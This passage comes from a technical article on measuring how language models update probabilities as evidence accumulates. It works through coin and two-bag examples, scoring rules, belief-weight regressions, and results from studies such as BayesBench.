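Now suppose that nine bags in ten are mostly red. Before any draw, a perfect reasoner guesses that the bag is mostly red and is right 90% of the time. One or two chips can't change that answer, since even two blue chips lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.62. Accuracy therefore stays at 90% through the first two draws, while the reasoner's belief that the bag is mostly red ranges from 0.62 to 0.98 depending on the chips. A third draw raises accuracy only to 91%, because the prior was already right in most cases.

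A curve can also be flat because the added observations are uninformative. If the agent has to clear the same pile of blocks whatever word it wants to spell, seeing it clear them should not change an observer's beliefs about the word.

Gains and losses can cancel as well. Suppose that between the 10% and 30% levels, a model corrects 15 of 100 answers and changes 15 others from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same even though 30 answers changed. The model isn't anchored, but it may not be weighing evidence either, because its answers to the same prompt might vary between runs. Running each prompt twice would show how many of the 30 changes are noise.

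### Choosing which observations to show

A condition with no observations measures the prior directly, but the prompt should state that no observations have arrived yet. Otherwise, a model might treat an empty list as evidence that the agent did nothing.

Using the same cases at every level prevents changes in the mix of problems from affecting the curve. It also lets the tester count how many answers changed and in which direction, which exposes gains and losses that cancel out. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used both controls in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. In each of three areas of biology, they took 256 hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene, and asked for the probability of each given every number of related results from 0 to 16.

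The shape of an accuracy curve can depend on whether the model sees prefixes or random subsets of a plan. A prefix is an unbroken sequence of actions from the start of the plan, while a random subset can include actions from any stage. If the model that relies on the last action saw prefixes, its accuracy would be 10% at every partial level and 100% at the end, instead of climbing smoothly. Prefixes also avoid the impossible-looking gaps that confused some models in the goal-recognition sweep. However, a longer prefix contains both more actions and later ones, and later actions may be easier to interpret. Comparing a prefix with a random subset of the same size separates the effect of seeing later actions from the effect of seeing more of them.

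Shuffling is a fair test when the order of the observations carries no information, as with chips drawn from a bag, because a model should then end with the same belief in any order. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested models that recommend flights to a user after watching the user's earlier choices. A model trained to imitate a Bayesian recommender agreed with it 84% of the time, and shuffling the earlier choices made no significant difference. But average agreement can stay the same when individual changes cancel out, so it is safer to compare a model's beliefs about the same case under different orders. When Igoe and colleagues rearranged fixed sets of results, one of their trained models favoured the earlier results by about a deciban, a factor of 1.26 in the odds.

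Plans are different because the order of their actions is evidence. Putting C on U and then picking it up is quite different from picking C up and then putting it on U. Shuffling a plan therefore destroys information, and a model whose answers stay the same after the shuffle is probably ignoring the order.

### Borrowing another case's observations

The most direct test of anchoring keeps the list of candidate answers the same and replaces the observations with those from another case. For example, two agents might start from the same arrangement of blocks, one building RED and the other BED, with both words on the list. The tester gives the model two prompts, one with the first agent's actions above the list and one with the second agent's. Any bias the model has about the list, such as a preference for common words or for the first position, applies to both prompts, so it can't explain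 a difference between the answers.

In log-odds, with *W* for the total weight of evidence, the comparison is

$$(\text{prior} + W_{\text{RED}}) - (\text{prior} + W_{\text{BED}}) = W_{\text{RED}} - W_{\text{BED}}$$

The prior drops out, so nobody needs to measure it. A fully anchored model gives a difference of zero.

Checking only whether the model's answer changes can make a perfect reasoner look as if it ignores the evidence. With a prior of 0.99 for the mostly red bag, the reference posterior is 0.9997 after four red chips and 0.77 after four blue ones, so the right answer is the mostly red bag both times. The log-odds in the two cases differ by 6.78 for a perfect reasoner, 3.39 for the halving reasoner and zero for the one that ignores the chips. A tester who can see only the chosen answers needs pairs of cases whose correct answers differ. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of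 legal reasoning, faced this problem when it changed which legal authority a model had to apply and kept the facts of the case fixed. Two authorities can support the same verdict, so the study treats the cases with different correct verdicts as the cleaner test.

Sometimes the two cases can't share a single list or question, but each question can be paired with each set of observations. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) does this with a model that answers questions about video. On identical frames, the model was right 77.9% of the time when the frames contained the evidence for the question asked, and 63.9% when they contained the evidence for the other question. Swapping the questions on only one set of frames could pick up a fixed difference between them, such as their length or wording, but using every pairing cancels that difference out.

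Passing a swap test shows that observations affect the model's answer, but not that the model combines them. A model that looks only for the last action would pass easily, because the observations swapped in from another plan include that plan's last action. The swapped-in observations also have to be possible in their new setting. If they mention a block that isn't on the table, the model has good reason to disregard them.

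### Longer prompts and missing answers

More observations make the prompt longer, and a model that performs poorly on long prompts may fall back on its first guess. If the extra evidence alone would raise accuracy by 15 points but the extra length lowers it by 15, the curve is flat and looks like anchoring.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that longer context can greatly reduce accuracy even when a model can still retrieve all the relevant information. When irrelevant essays stretched problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. In one example with 25,000 blank spaces, a model correctly restated that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

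Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that length causes little of the accuracy loss when the task is to look something up. Small models had to find a secret code in a long text. Ordinary filler barely lowered one model's accuracy at lengths up to 32,000 tokens, but filler made of similar sentences about other codes cut it to between 11 and 21%. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item. Nothing marked which code was correct, so any reader would have lost some accuracy.

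The results disagree less than the titles suggest, because answering exam questions and looking up a code are different tasks. Liu also tried exam questions with about 4,000 tokens of padding. One model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with ordinary text and 36.0% with blank space. A control for length should therefore use ordinary visible sentences. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses a short passage about a town library in place of new coin tosses. In a sweep, the tester would show the 10% observations with enough filler to match the length of the full prompt, and any drop in accuracy from adding the filler would be due to length.

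Prompt length is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's flat curve in goal recognition, since Gusmão and colleagues report that its average prompt grew only from 2,031 to 2,266 tokens between the lowest and highest levels. A more plausible explanation is that outdated lines in the prompt compete with current ones. If a container moves three times, the prompt has three lines about where it is, and only the last is still true. A model that uses an outdated line will seem to ignore new evidence, and neutral filler can't reproduce that mistake. Adding every container's current position to the prompt would show whether tracking was the problem.

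Missing answers can flatten a curve too. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right at the lowest evidence level. At the highest level, half its outputs are empty or unreadable, and it gets 80% of the rest right. If the missing answers count as wrong, accuracy is 40% at both levels. A limit on output length can cut off answers when longer evidence leads to longer reasoning. In the goal-recognition sweep, Qwen 3.5-9B's average output grew from about 13,700 tokens to 18,100.

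Reporting the rate of unreadable answers separately helps, but scoring only the readable ones still overstates the model's accuracy if it fails mostly on hard cases. Comparing only cases with a readable answer at every evidence level is better. The worst remedy is software that fills each gap with the model's last valid answer, because this makes the model appear anchored to its earlier belief even when it isn't.

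### Scoring the size of an update

Stated probabilities need a score that rewards honesty. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The Brier score is the most common. For *N* forecasts *p*, with *y* equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

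Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If the reference posterior is *b*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

The last term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The rest is the squared distance from the reference posterior, so the best report is *b* itself. After a surplus of two reds from an even prior, *b* is 0.845. The expected Brier score is then 0.131 for the correct reasoner, 0.146 for the doubling one, 0.152 for the halving one and 0.250 for the one that ignores the chips. Accuracy couldn't separate the first three. The score also shows learning that accuracy misses when nine bags in ten are mostly red. The reasoner's accuracy stays at 90%, but its expected Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.084 after one draw and 0.077 after two.

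Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, point out that when the same model answers the same cases under two prompts, the uncertainty term cancels, so the difference in Brier scores estimates which prompt brings the model closer to the reference posterior. The comparison requires only the outcomes of the cases, so it works even when the posterior can't be calculated.

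The Brier score still mixes the prior with the updating. A model with an excellent prior that never updates can beat one that updates perfectly from a poor prior. To isolate updating, take the change in the model's log-odds after each observation and regress it on the change in the reference posterior's log-odds:

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = c + s\,\Delta_{\text{reference}}$$

The slope *s* is 1 when the model updates by the right amount, below 1 when it underreacts, above 1 when it overreacts, and 0 when it ignores the evidence.

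Suppose a model starts at 0.50 in the two-bag task and reports these probabilities for the mostly red bag:

| Chip drawn | Reference change | Model's probability | Model's log-odds | Model's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.85 | 0.62 | 0.49 | +0.49 |
| Red | +0.85 | 0.71 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| Blue | −0.85 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −0.32 |
| Red | +0.85 | 0.74 | 1.05 | +0.47 |

The reference change takes only two values, so the fitted line runs through the model's average change for each colour. A red chip raises the model's log-odds by 0.455 on average and the blue chip lowers them by 0.320, a difference of 0.775. The difference should be 1.695. The slope is therefore 0.775/1.695, or 0.46, which means the model moves a little less than half as far as it should.

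The constant *c* is also worth reporting, because the slope alone can miss a built-in drift towards one answer. A model that doubles its response to every red chip and ignores every blue one has a slope of exactly one, but its constant is 0.85. A model without such a drift should have a constant near zero.

The regression uses log-odds because one red chip should move a belief from 0.50 to 0.70 but from 0.967 only to 0.986, and these changes are equal in log-odds. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) shows that the scale can change the result. Models estimating patients' risk moved 4.8 percentage points further on subtle bad news than on matching good news. When the researchers divided each change by the room left to move in that direction, good news had a slightly larger effect. For strong evidence, bad news still had the larger effect on both scales.

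A slope on changes also takes for granted that the model carries its previous belief forward at full strength. Economists often drop this assumption by using a model from 1980 that gives the prior a weight of its own, as in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024):

$$\text{log-odds after} = \beta\,(\text{log-odds before}) + \alpha\,(\text{weight of evidence})$$

Bayes' rule gives the prior and the evidence a weight of one each. In an experiment with people, *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated a weight of 0.681 on the prior (β) and 2.196 on the evidence (α), so its subjects underweighted their priors and overweighted the evidence. Someone with those weights who starts at 0.90 and sees evidence that favours neither side would drop to 0.82. If we measured only the change in belief, that drop would look like a response to contrary evidence, although there was none.

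Readers should check the direction of a published slope. Igoe and colleagues had no reference posterior for their biological hypotheses, so they measured how much the actual odds of a hypothesis being true changed for each unit of a model's update. On their scale, a value below one means *over*reaction. One of their trained models made the most accurate forecasts of any they tested, with a Brier score of 0.177, but its slope was 0.41, which means its individual updates were more than twice as large as the outcomes justified.

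## Tasks in which the correct posterior is known

A tester who knows the reference posterior after every observation can judge each of a model's updates. Testers rarely know it in real cases. For example, a single election result doesn't show whether a forecast of 60% a month earlier was right. But if the tester invents the process that generates the observations, they can calculate the reference posterior and immediately mark each of the model's answers as too high or too low.

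### A coin of unknown bias

The two-bag task that psychologists gave to people has only two possible answers. A coin that could have any bias has infinitely many, yet its reference is easier to calculate. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{\text{heads} + 1}{\text{flips} + 2}$$

This is the Beta-Bernoulli formula. It takes its name from the beta distribution, which describes the belief about the bias, and the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single flip. The prior acts like two imaginary flips, one heads and one tails. Here is a short run:

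| Flips so far | Calculation | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| Heads, heads | 3/4 | 0.750 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 3/5 | 0.600 |
| Heads, heads, tails, heads | 4/6 | 0.667 |

The correct update shrinks as flips accumulate. The first head raises the probability by almost 17 percentage points. After 75 heads in 100 flips, one more head raises it only from 0.745 to 0.748.

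A different prior changes the number of imaginary flips. With α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is (α + heads)/(α + β + flips), as in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025). Someone who thinks most coins are close to fair might start with ten of each. After 8 heads in 10 flips, this person expects heads with a probability of 0.60, while the uniform prior gives 0.75, and both are correct updates. The prompts in the experiments below don't tell the model which prior to use, so a model whose early answers differ from the reference may simply have started with another reasonable prior. This explanation becomes less plausible with more flips, because the answers from different priors converge. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the two priors give 0.71 and 0.75.

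### Poor priors or short memories

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on such coins. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and OLMoE families and had at most about 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were further trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 different wordings, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word.

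Every model favoured heads before it was shown any flips. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, the base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%, whatever the stated figure. The instruction-trained models did slightly better, mainly when the stated figure was 0 or 100%. Showing example flips worked much better than stating the figure. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B considerably closer to the coin's true bias, although a gap remained even after 100. In a separate family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models were no better at using the examples, and the largest was generally somewhat worse.

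Li and colleagues found one reason the stated bias had so little effect. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of flips, its prediction followed a record of 64 flips fairly closely and the stated bias hardly at all. When Li and colleagues instead asked small models for an estimate, the answers followed the stated bias much more than the record. Gupta and colleagues read only continuations, so their models may have registered the stated bias even though their next-word predictions didn't show it.

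To study updates one at a time, Gupta and colleagues showed models 100 flips from a coin that changed halfway, from 75% heads to 25%. They compared the models' predictions with those of a forgetful reasoner, who shrinks the old counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + h, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + (1-h)$$

Here *h* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the prediction is α/(α + β). With γ = 1, the reasoner forgets nothing. Values of γ below 1 fitted the models better, in some cases almost perfectly. Gupta and colleagues concluded that models make Bayesian updates with "a slight discount factor", and that most deviations from the correct posterior come from poor priors rather than faulty updates.

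The fitted values make that conclusion hard to accept. In a long run, the weights of all past flips add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the length of the model's memory in flips:

| Model | Discount factor γ | Memory in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
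| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

After twenty heads in a row, a single tail should lower the probability of heads from 0.95 to 0.91. With the discount factor of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability drops from nearly 1 to 0.47. This overreaction to the latest flip doesn't come from the prior, which discounting erases along with the old flips. After 50 flips, less than 1% of the prior's weight remains at any discount factor in the table. A bias towards heads can therefore explain errors in the first flips but, if these fits are right, not errors near the end.

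However, forgetting earlier flips was useful in this test. By the hundredth flip, about half of all the flips have been heads, so a reasoner that weights them equally predicts 0.5 for a coin that now lands heads a quarter of the time. A Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also rely more on recent flips. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a faulty update from a reasonable suspicion that the coin might change. Researchers could distinguish them by keeping the coin's bias fixed and telling the model that it is fixed.

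*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found the same forgetting with dice and with numbers scattered around an average, again with a change halfway. Every fitted discount factor was below 1. The difference between a model and its best-fitting forgetful reasoner was typically less than 13% of the total error, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the models update in a principled way. This is good evidence that the forgetful reasoner describes the models well, but it doesn't show that their updates are right, because the rest of the error includes any error caused by forgetting.

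The length of a model's memory may also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues report that instruction training shortened memory in the models they tested, including Mistral-7B, whereas it lengthened Mistral's memory in the coin test.

### BayesBench and its coins

According to Samanta and colleagues, the agreement with Bayes' rule that Gupta and colleagues found is "highly circumstantial" in current models. Their benchmark, BayesBench, tracks a model's beliefs step by step in four settings: coin flips, film ratings, social conflicts and medical symptoms. The first two have an exact reference posterior, while in the other two the tester knows only the right final answer.

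The researchers tested seven open models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They presented the evidence either all at once in a fresh prompt or piece by piece over a conversation. At each step they asked a multiple-choice question and read the token probabilities of the answer letters.

Averaging the answers can cancel a bias toward one letter, because each option was paired once with each letter. Suppose a model's probability for heads should be 0.7, but it adds 0.1 to whichever option is labeled A. It gives heads 0.8 when heads is A and 0.6 when heads is B, so the average is 0.7. The bias cancels exactly only if each position adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

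The benchmark measures error in two ways. The mean absolute error compares single numbers, such as the model's probability of heads and the reference probability. The total variation distance compares whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 100 for distributions that don't overlap.

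In the coin setting, each model saw 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75% of the time. Predictions for the three coins moved apart as flips accumulated, more clearly in the larger models. Small models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while large models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the reference probability was still far from either.

The overshooting could be overreaction, but a model asked to predict the next flip may just be choosing the best answer, as with the question "which bag?" For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the best answer is heads every time, and larger models may be better at finding it.

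The coin test also reveals little about accumulation, because every question after the first flip included the running totals of heads and tails, so a model could ignore the flips and answer from the totals. How the flips were delivered still mattered, especially for small models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen had an average error of 26.4 points when it received one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message and 18.2 with all 100 together. With one flip per message, it did worse than if it had never updated and always answered 0.5. That would have given an average error of about 18 points, from misses of nearly 25 on each of the two biased coins and only a few on the fair one.

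### Finding the hidden cause without using it

In the film setting, the model has to infer which of four types of viewer a new user is from their ratings, and predict how they would rate another film. Samanta and colleagues derived the types from real ratings: fans of dark thrillers (12% of users), family films (18%), blockbusters (28%) and arthouse classics (42%). The prompt gives each type's size and average rating for each of 50 films, with neutral labels in place of titles and genres. The new user's 50 ratings then arrive one at a time, and the model answers both questions at several points.

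The two answers should be connected:

$$P(\text{rating}) = \sum_{k} P(\text{type } k)\, P(\text{rating} \mid \text{type } k)$$

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the user being of a type that gives the film 4.5 stars on average, and 10% to a type that gives it 2. It should predict 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2, or 4.25 stars. If it predicts 3.25, the midpoint of the two averages, it has inferred the user's likely type but not used that inference in its prediction. A service built on such a model could describe its customers accurately and still recommend the wrong films.

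The distances from the reference posterior, averaged over the trials, seem to show this fault getting worse with size:

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

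Between the smallest and the largest model, the distance for the type falls from 61.4 to 45.4, while the distance for the rating rises from 28.1 to 53.0. Within each family, the rating distance rises with each increase in model size, but the rise isn't steady across the whole table, because Qwen 32B's ratings are the furthest from the reference.

However, the larger models' higher distances don't necessarily mean that they have less information about the film. Suppose the reference gives one to five stars probabilities of 5, 10, 25, 40 and 20%. A model that puts 100% on four stars is at a distance of 60, while a model that puts 20% on each rating is at a distance of 25. Yet the first model's average rating of 4 is closer to the correct 3.6 than the second model's average of 3. The small models may therefore have low distances because they spread their probability widely, and the large models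 may have high ones because they are overconfident or choose the single best answer. Consistent with this, the error in the average number of stars generally fell or levelled off as ratings came in.

The reference also has an unfair advantage because it includes each type's ratings of the film in question, which the prompt leaves out so that the model can't look up the answer. The model has to guess these ratings from the film's anonymous genre labels, so even if it identified the user's type perfectly, it could still be far from the reference on the rating. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their reference uses more detailed information than the prompt provides, and treat the reference as an upper bound.

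A second test gives better evidence that models fail to use what they infer. Samanta and colleagues told each model which type it had itself judged most likely, then asked for the rating again. A model that was already using its inference should gain little from the reminder. Several models improved, modestly and unevenly, even though the conversation already contained their earlier guesses about the type. A wrong guess could also make later answers less accurate, because it stays in the conversation. Running the test with neutral replies in place of the guesses would show whether it does.

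### When the model takes part in the conversation

The other two settings use ordinary language, where nobody can calculate the exact posterior. The tester can still check whether evidence shifts a model's answers in the right direction, and whether irrelevant changes in presentation also shift them.

To test social judgment, Samanta and colleagues took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The votes went against the writer in 14 posts. Another language model split each story into short pieces. In the passive version, the tested model read the pieces in order, with only neutral acknowledgements in between. In the active version, a second copy of the model played the writer and told the story in conversation, while the tested model responded as an advisor. The simulated writer was neutral, self-blaming or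 defensive.

Taking part led the models to give a lower probability that the writer was at fault than they gave when they read the same facts passively. This leniency was strongest early on, when the story was mostly background. It shrank in larger models as more damaging facts emerged, but tended to persist in smaller ones. Averaging the error over guilty and innocent writers hides most of this effect, because leniency raises the error for guilty writers and lowers it for innocent ones.

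Some models moved in the wrong direction, a problem that is visible even without an exact posterior. On the 14 posts where the writer was at fault, Qwen 14B began with a probability of fault of about 0.63 and ended between 0.07 and 0.18, depending on the writer's manner. Yet the evidence turned against the writer as the stories went on. In the last third, 54% of the pieces of evidence counted against the writer and 31% counted in the writer's favour.

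The writer's manner did not significantly affect the final verdicts, but it did affect the advice. When a simulated writer apologised for texting someone late at night, Llama 3B replied that the writer had done nothing wrong. The probability it assigned to the writer being at fault fell from 0.46 at the start to 0.25 at the end. Models pushed back against deserved self-blame in 6 to 20% of their replies to self-blaming writers, and in no more than 5% of their replies to other writers.

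In another story, a brewery employee admits to taking damaged cans home despite an explicit ban. Llama 8B gave a final probability of fault of 0.06, while Llama 70B gave 1.0, which agreed with the vote. But Llama 70B had started at 1.0 and dropped to 0.0 before recovering, and these updates were far too large. Even allowing for rounding, the drop would require as much evidence as about seven blue chips in the two-bag task, and the model made it after one piece of background.

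It isn't clear how much of the leniency comes from taking part in the conversation, because the active version differed in other ways too. Its instructions told the model to have a conversation with the writer, while the passive version's told it to judge. The simulator also reworded the facts, and the model's own sympathetic replies stayed in its context. Changing one of these at a time would show which ones matter.

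The medical setting used 100 cases, balanced across four levels of urgency: emergency, urgent, observation and routine. A simulated patient revealed the symptoms one by one. Some patients reported them accurately, while others exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a diagnosis they had found online. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

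Average error on urgency nevertheless stayed roughly flat as symptoms accumulated. The models did respond to the symptoms, raising their estimates of urgency more for alarming ones than for neutral or reassuring ones. But they had trouble combining the symptoms with the patient's style and turning the result into one of the four levels. As with the films, telling a model which style it had inferred improved its answers in several cases.

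Style can't explain all the errors, because the models also made many errors with patients who reported accurately. They recognised nearly all emergencies but misclassified 54 to 95% of urgent cases, often as emergencies. Smaller models overestimated the urgency of observation cases, while larger ones underestimated it.

With accurate patients, taking part again lowered the final probability that five of the seven models gave the correct level, by 0.05 to 0.17 compared with reading the symptoms passively. For Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, the difference was within the noise.

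### Older models and one-letter answers

The seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they had to answer without reasoning first. The trend with model size in two families is useful, but it can't be extended to the strongest current models. Age may matter less than the lack of reasoning. Filbry and colleagues found inaccurate updates in models from different families and release years, but the three models they compared with and without reasoning all came much closer to the reference posterior when they could reason.

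Reasoning also changes what the coin test measures. A model that can write out its working needs only to reproduce the Beta-Bernoulli formula and divide two numbers. A perfect run would then show that the model can use the formula, which is weak evidence about how it would update where no formula is available.

### The other BayesBench

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduced a separate benchmark that is also called BayesBench. It tests how nine models judge magnitudes, such as the ratio of two lines or the length of a conversation, and how they combine a text description with a picture. The standard Bayesian solution is to weight each source by its reliability. If the picture's errors have nine times the variance of the text's, the text should get 90% of the weight.

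The main finding is that an accurate model can still weight evidence badly. GPT-5 Mini judged distances in a maze almost perfectly from text alone, but when it also had a picture, which was less reliable than the text, it gave the picture too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall score, which combines accuracy, efficiency in combining text and pictures, and whether a model relies more on its prior when a picture is blurred or more context is available. These scores can't be compared with the distances that Samanta and colleagues report.

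## How many observations a belief is worth

A model can match the reference posterior exactly and still respond wrongly to the next observation. With the uniform prior from the coin tasks, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty. If that toss comes up heads, the probability should rise to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

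Li and colleagues therefore separate a belief's content, the model's current prediction, from its belief weight, the number of new observations the belief is worth when the model revises it. The two beliefs about the coin have the same content, but the one based on two tosses should have a weight of 2 and the one based on forty should have a weight of 40. A model is too stubborn if its belief weight is well above the number of tosses it has seen and too changeable if the weight is well below it, even though it may predict 0.5 in either case.

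Psychologists make a similar distinction between the strength of evidence and its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, which Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, identify with the proportion in a sample. Weight here means how reliable the evidence is, which depends on the sample's size. Griffin and Tversky (2012, reprinted from 1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, used the distinction to explain why people are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. Their explanation, as summarised by Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, is that people attend too much to strength and too little to weight. In the two-bag task, four reds in four draws and twelve reds in twenty justify the same belief. Someone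 who looks mainly at the proportion will feel surer after the first sample, because it is all red.

### Old tosses against new ones

To measure belief weight, Li and colleagues give a model some evidence about a coin, add *m* new tosses, and read its prediction again. They repeat this with different proportions of heads in the old evidence (π) and in the new tosses (κ), then fit a line:

$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

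The slope *a* is the influence that the old evidence still has, and *S* is the influence of all the new tosses together. One new toss therefore has an influence of *S*/*m*. Dividing *a* by that amount gives the number of new tosses that the old belief can match:

$$w = \frac{a}{S/m} = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal observer, *w* is the number of old tosses. Suppose the observer's prior is worth *w*₀ imaginary flips, α₀ of them heads. After *n* old and *m* new tosses, the prediction is

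$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{\alpha_0 + n\pi + m\kappa}{w_0 + n + m}$$

so *a* is *n*/(*w*₀ + *n* + *m*) and *S* is *m*/(*w*₀ + *n* + *m*). The denominators cancel in the ratio, leaving *w* = *n*.

Here is the calculation for 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, with a uniform prior. The last column belongs to an invented model:

| Heads in the old 64 | Heads in the new 16 | Ideal observer | Invented model |
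|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 0.744 | 0.725 |
| 48 | 4 | 0.646 | 0.525 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.354 | 0.475 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.256 | 0.275 |

Raising the old proportion from 25 to 75% raises the ideal observer's prediction by 0.390, which makes *a* 0.780. The same rise in the new proportion adds 0.098, which makes *S* 0.195. The belief weight is 16 × 0.780/0.195, or 64. For the invented model, *a* is 0.5 and *S* is 0.4, so its belief weight is 20, which means it gives the 64 tosses it was shown as much weight as the ideal observer would give 20.

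Because *w* is a ratio, errors that affect old and new evidence equally don't change it. If a model squeezed all its probabilities halfway towards 0.5, both slopes would halve and *w* would still be 64, but comparing the model's updates with those of the reference posterior would show underreaction. Belief weight can't replace that comparison because it measures only how the model balances its existing beliefs against new evidence.

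### Six ways to set a belief

Li and colleagues set beliefs by six routes. Each has its own correct belief weight:

| Route | What the model receives | Correct belief weight |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The outcomes in order | The number of outcomes |
| Summary | The counts of heads and tails | The total count |
| Stated rate | A source's report of the probability of heads, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on trust in the source |
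| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Infinite |
| Steering | A record, plus a change to the model's internal activations that pushes its prediction up or down | That of the record |
| Transplant | A short record, with activations copied from the end of a 64-toss record | 64 |

A record and its summary are the same evidence, so any difference between them is the model's doing.

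The researchers also measured each belief in two ways. A continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next item in the text. An estimate is its answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads is on the next one. An ideal observer's answers would all imply the same probability of heads.

Of the nine open models, three have 8 to 12 billion parameters, three have 27 to 32 billion, and three have between 122 and 397 billion. The researchers ran the six smaller models themselves, which let them read token probabilities and alter activations. They relied on sampled answers from the three largest. In the main tests, every model answered without reasoning first.

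### What 64 tosses were worth

These are the belief weights for 64 tosses, read from the models' estimates. Every entry should be 64:

| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
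| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave records the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and summaries the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models were no more accurate. The belief weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the models up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. The errors also went in different directions. Qwen3.8-27B gave a summary much more weight than the record it summarised, while Qwen3-8B did the opposite when asked about the next toss.

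Llama-3.1-8B's expected count hardly depended on the record, so its value of 25 is for a belief with almost no content. Qwen3-235B's 100 is an average over very different answers, not a measure of one firm belief. After the model had read a summary and sixteen new tosses, 74% of its answers repeated the summary's proportion unchanged. Some of the others added the new tosses to the old counts, and some just followed the new tosses.

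The total stated in a summary had little effect on the smaller models' belief weights. In a separate set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's expected-count answers implied a belief weight of 71 for a summary of 8 tosses and 52 for a summary of 64, both with wide margins of error. Qwen3.8-27B's belief weight rose too much with the total, from 14 for a summary of 8 to 205 for a summary of 64.

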